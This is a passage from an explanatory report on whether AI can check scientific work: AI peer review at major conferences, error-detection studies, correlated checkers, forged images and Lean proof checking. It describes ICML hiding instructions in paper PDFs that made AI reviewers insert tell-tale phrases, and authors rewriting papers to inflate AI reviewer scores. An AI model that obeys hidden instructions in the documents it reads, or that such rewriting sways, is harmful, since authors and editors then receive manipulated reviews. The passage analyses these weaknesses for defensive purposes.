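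The FDA is also trying to get drugs into their first human trials sooner. In September, it launched a pilot program that pairs drug companies with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). If it works, more drugs could reach the later trials, where patients are the bottleneck. Inspectors could become a bottleneck too, because the FDA plans its inspections around the staff it has. If applications rose by half and inspections didn't, each application would get a third fewer inspections on average.

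These policies may change. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the one-trial default. Makary has since resigned, and Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that the agency is about to get its second temporary leader since May. The policies also apply only in the United States. The European Medicines Agency sets its own requirements, so a company that wants to sell a drug in Europe may still have to run a second trial.

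## Can AI do the checking?

AI can invent a paper, an invoice or a patient for almost nothing, so institutions have an obvious reason to try using AI to check them too. In autumn 2025, AAAI, a large AI conference, had an AI system review all 22,977 papers that reached its full review stage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. If AI reviews caught what people catch, and nobody had to check them, human hours would no longer limit how many papers a conference could examine.

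### Reviews that people passed off as their own

Many reviewers had started using AI without permission. In November 2025 Pangram, the company whose detector *Organization Science* used, analysed about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as having some AI involvement. ICLR allowed reviewers to polish their writing with AI, but a review written entirely by AI could break its code of ethics.

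The classifier sorted reviews into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated. As a test, Emi ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. It labelled about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully AI-generated, so false alarms on purely human writing can't explain the 21%. But the test couldn't measure how often the classifier confuses reviews that people wrote and AI heavily polished with reviews that AI wrote from scratch. Pangram also sells the classifier.

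Reviews with more AI-generated text tended to give papers higher scores. Emi takes this as evidence that reviewers had let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but people who rely on AI may also be more lenient reviewers to begin with.

*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports that ICLR ran two detectors on every review. It told area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh up each paper's reviews, which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. ICLR left the area chairs to decide whether those reviews were poor, because it didn't want to punish reviewers whose judgements were sound. It will remove reviewers who are repeatedly flagged for poor work from its pool. In an earlier statement, ICLR (2025) threatened to reject the papers of reviewers whose reviews contained false claims or invented references.

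ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, had some of its 2026 reviewers agree not to use AI at all. The organisers then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that an AI would read but people wouldn't see. An AI that followed it would include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 of these reviewers. ICML rejected 497 papers linked to those 506 people.

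The trap caught only people who gave the PDF to an AI and copied out the answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey afterwards admitted using AI. ICML had also randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to either the ban or a policy that allowed limited AI help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. But because so many reviewers ignored the ban, the two groups differed less than the organisers intended, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rule than about the effect of AI.

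### What happened when conferences used AI openly

AAAI labelled its AI reviews as such, left scores out of them and used them alongside the usual human reviews. Its system examined each paper in stages, including one for the experiments and one for correctness. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft review before finishing.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for spotting technical errors, but they also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Nearly half of the reviewers and chairs said the AI had overlooked something a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.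 People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI, so strong opinions for or against AI may have affected the results.

A year earlier, ICLR had tried something more modest, using AI to comment on the reviews instead of the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial. The AI sent reviewers private suggestions, for example to make a vague criticism more specific, or to look at a table that already answered their question. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group.

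Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers whose reviewers got feedback and 30.8% for the others, but chance could explain the difference. The trial didn't measure whether the revised reviews caught more errors.

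An AI review may also take authors more time to answer than it saves reviewers. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that journals usually require authors to answer every comment, and that no study has tested AI reviews under that condition. Li has seen AI produce more than 30 points about a single paper, in a review that cost less than a dollar. If each point took 20 minutes to answer, the authors would spend at least ten hours responding.

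### How many errors AI finds, and how many it imagines

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

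| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that none of the human reviewers had mentioned, and most of those were correct. Kim and colleagues allowed the AI models at most five criticisms per paper and consider this a stricter test than the human reviewers faced. The limit may have helped the models, because a reviewer who lists only five points can leave out the trivial ones.

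Tests with planted errors show how many flaws each reviewer missed, which these percentages don't. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers. AAAI's system found 64%, while an AI given one simple instruction found 43%. AAAI's system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on those that affected a paper's significance (45%). However, one AI wrote the errors and another judged whether the reviews had caught them. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best system found 71 of 100 errors and the worst found 30.

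Human reviewers found roughly 30% of major errors in the older *BMJ* experiment, but the errors and papers were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The AI tests also lack a count of false alarms. Without one, a high hit rate means little, because a program that flagged every sentence would find every inserted mistake.

Bianchi and colleagues did count false alarms, and found that about one flag in six was wrong. Their checker raised just over five flags per paper, but people judged only 27% of the flags to be substantive mistakes, so an editor would have to read nearly four flags to find each such mistake. At the same rate, a journal with 2,000 submissions would get about 10,500 flags. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 880 hours, or 26 minutes per paper. That is far less time than a full review takes, but it still requires people who understand the papers.

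Newer models may make fewer false claims. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 papers with reviews of the same papers by well-paid experts. The AI reviews did better on every measure and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

The main judge was another AI model, GPT-5.5, and Li cites the criticism that AI models think alike. Former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews, but Li doubts that they had read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth. King and Worthington tested whether their AI judge simply preferred AI writing style, but they didn't measure whether papers improved more after an AI review.

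### Rewriting a paper to please the checker

An author who wants a good review has a reason to find out what raises an AI reviewer's scores. Ananya (2026) covered the problem for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They gave an AI model 60 papers, each with an AI review, and asked it to rewrite the presentation of each paper without changing the science. The rewrites raised the scores from AI reviewers by an average of 0.45 points.

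Some of that increase could be deserved if the rewriting made the papers clearer. But it took a single instruction and no skill, and it broke no conference rules. Even before the rewriting, the AI reviewers scored papers higher than human reviewers did. One based on GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and one based on Claude averaged 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the humans.

A forger who can use the same checker as the journal can do even better by testing several versions of a fake paper and submitting one that passes. Suppose the checker stops 90% of fakes. If the forger generates ten versions and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 30 versions, the chance is 96%. Access to the checker also helps honest authors, who can correct mistakes before they submit. But a journal that relies on a public checker should expect it to catch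 far fewer fakes in practice than in tests.

### When two checkers miss the same thing

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 10% of faulty papers, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Two copies of the same checker, making identical mistakes, will still miss 10%. Between those extremes, the share that both miss is

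*m² + c × m × (1 − m),*

where m is the share that each one misses and c is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between the two checkers' misses | Faulty papers that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

Even a moderate correlation therefore removes much of the benefit. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper. Criticisms from two AI models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with only 3% for criticisms from two people. Part of the gap may be due to the limit of five criticisms, since one shared concern makes up more of a short list. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. Neither study directly measured whether AI reviewers miss the same problems, but this is probably true to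 some extent if they tend to notice the same ones.

AI systems don't all miss the same errors, though. The best system in Litvak's test missed 29 errors by itself, while all the systems together missed only the seven omissions. Adding more systems would help only if one of them could detect that kind of omission.

One human reviewer plus one AI may be better than two AIs. In Kim and colleagues' study, an AI model raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, almost the same as the 26% that another human raised. Replacing one member of a human panel with AI therefore reduced the variety of points only slightly, but replacing all of them reduced it much more, because three AI models together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' points.

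An AI checker can also make the same mistakes as the author. If a researcher uses an AI model to analyse data and it misinterprets a variable, the same model may repeat the error when it checks the analysis. Journal editors who knew which model the author had used could choose a different one, but authors often don't disclose this, and different models can make the same error.

### Can AI recognise a forged image?

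A model can sometimes recognise its own work. In a test with fake photographs of faces, *Beyond Generation* (2026) found that Google's Gemini recognised all of its own images, even after the researchers had removed the identifying watermarks.

Documents seem to be harder to check. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) found existing detectors unreliable on AI-made images of documents. The detectors did even worse on documents that had been edited digitally and never printed and photographed. Auditors mostly receive documents in digital form.

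Image generators are also leaving fewer traces. According to *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 have cleaner textures and fewer of the flaws that older detectors look for. The paper's own detector had an accuracy of about 95.8% on a test set of such images. If it were that accurate on both real and fake documents, and 20 of every 1,000 were fake, about two-thirds of the documents it flagged would be real.

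AI also has trouble checking research figures. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on more than 4,000 questions about manipulated figures, some of them from retracted papers. The best model, GPT-5, scored 56% overall. Its score for identifying how someone had altered a duplicated image fell from 38% to 17% as the number of alterations rose from one to three. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better, but someone who wants to hide a copied image can also use current tools.

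### Why code is easier to check

AI code review involves the same trade-off between missed faults and false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 changes to a program are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 24 of those along with 10% of the sound ones. It will raise 121 warnings, 97 of them wrong. Engineers who find that four warnings in five are wrong may start to ignore them all.

In software, unlike in most research, a computer can check an AI reviewer's warning before anyone reads it. The reviewer can write a test that should fail if the fault is real, and if the test passes, the system can discard the warning. This is why curl's maintainers ask for a script that triggers each reported flaw. No test can settle some complaints, such as that the code will be hard to maintain, and someone still has to decide whether the behaviour a test demonstrates is wrong.

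The company that He and colleagues studied can't tell from its revert rate what its AI reviewers miss. It could find out by planting faults in some code changes, including faults typical of the model that writes most of its code, and removing them before release.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on an AI's judgement. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program at its core, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

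People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. They write in Lean that, for any number, there are two larger primes that differ by *at most* 2. Lean may accept a proof of this, but the statement allows both primes to be the same number, so it means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. People also have to check the definitions and any extra assumptions, although Lean can list the axioms that a proof relies on. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new or interesting.

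In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse), Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A human reader can easily miss a sign error on page 30 of a proof, but the proof checker Lean will reject the step unless the error is in the formal statement.

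About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That is roughly 325 of the 722. If a mathematician needs 20 hours to check a proof by hand, checking all 722 would take more than 14,000 hours. If the manuscripts with code need only an hour each, to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim, the total drops to about 8,300 hours, nearly all of it for the 397 without code. If every manuscript had code, people could check them all in 722 hours. Checking proofs in this field could become nearly as quick as producing them, provided that AI also writes the formal versions.

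### Why audits and trials have no equivalent

Lean can settle whether a proof is valid because everything it needs is in the file. Whether a company sold $1 million of goods, or whether a patient's blood pressure fell, depends on what happened outside the file. Software can check that the invoices add up and that the published averages match the individual participant data, but a forger can fabricate records that pass both checks.

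A digital signature is the nearest thing to a proof in an audit. If a bank digitally signed its statements, an auditor's software could confirm within seconds that a statement came from the bank and that nobody had altered it since. Even a very good image generator couldn't fake the signature without the bank's secret key. But an auditor relying on a signed statement would miss the same problems as with any other confirmation from the bank.

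Trials could use signatures too. A blood pressure monitor could sign each reading with the time and its serial number, which would stop a researcher from inventing readings and passing them off as the monitor's. The signature wouldn't show whose arm was in the cuff, so the researcher could still take all the readings from a colleague instead of from patients.
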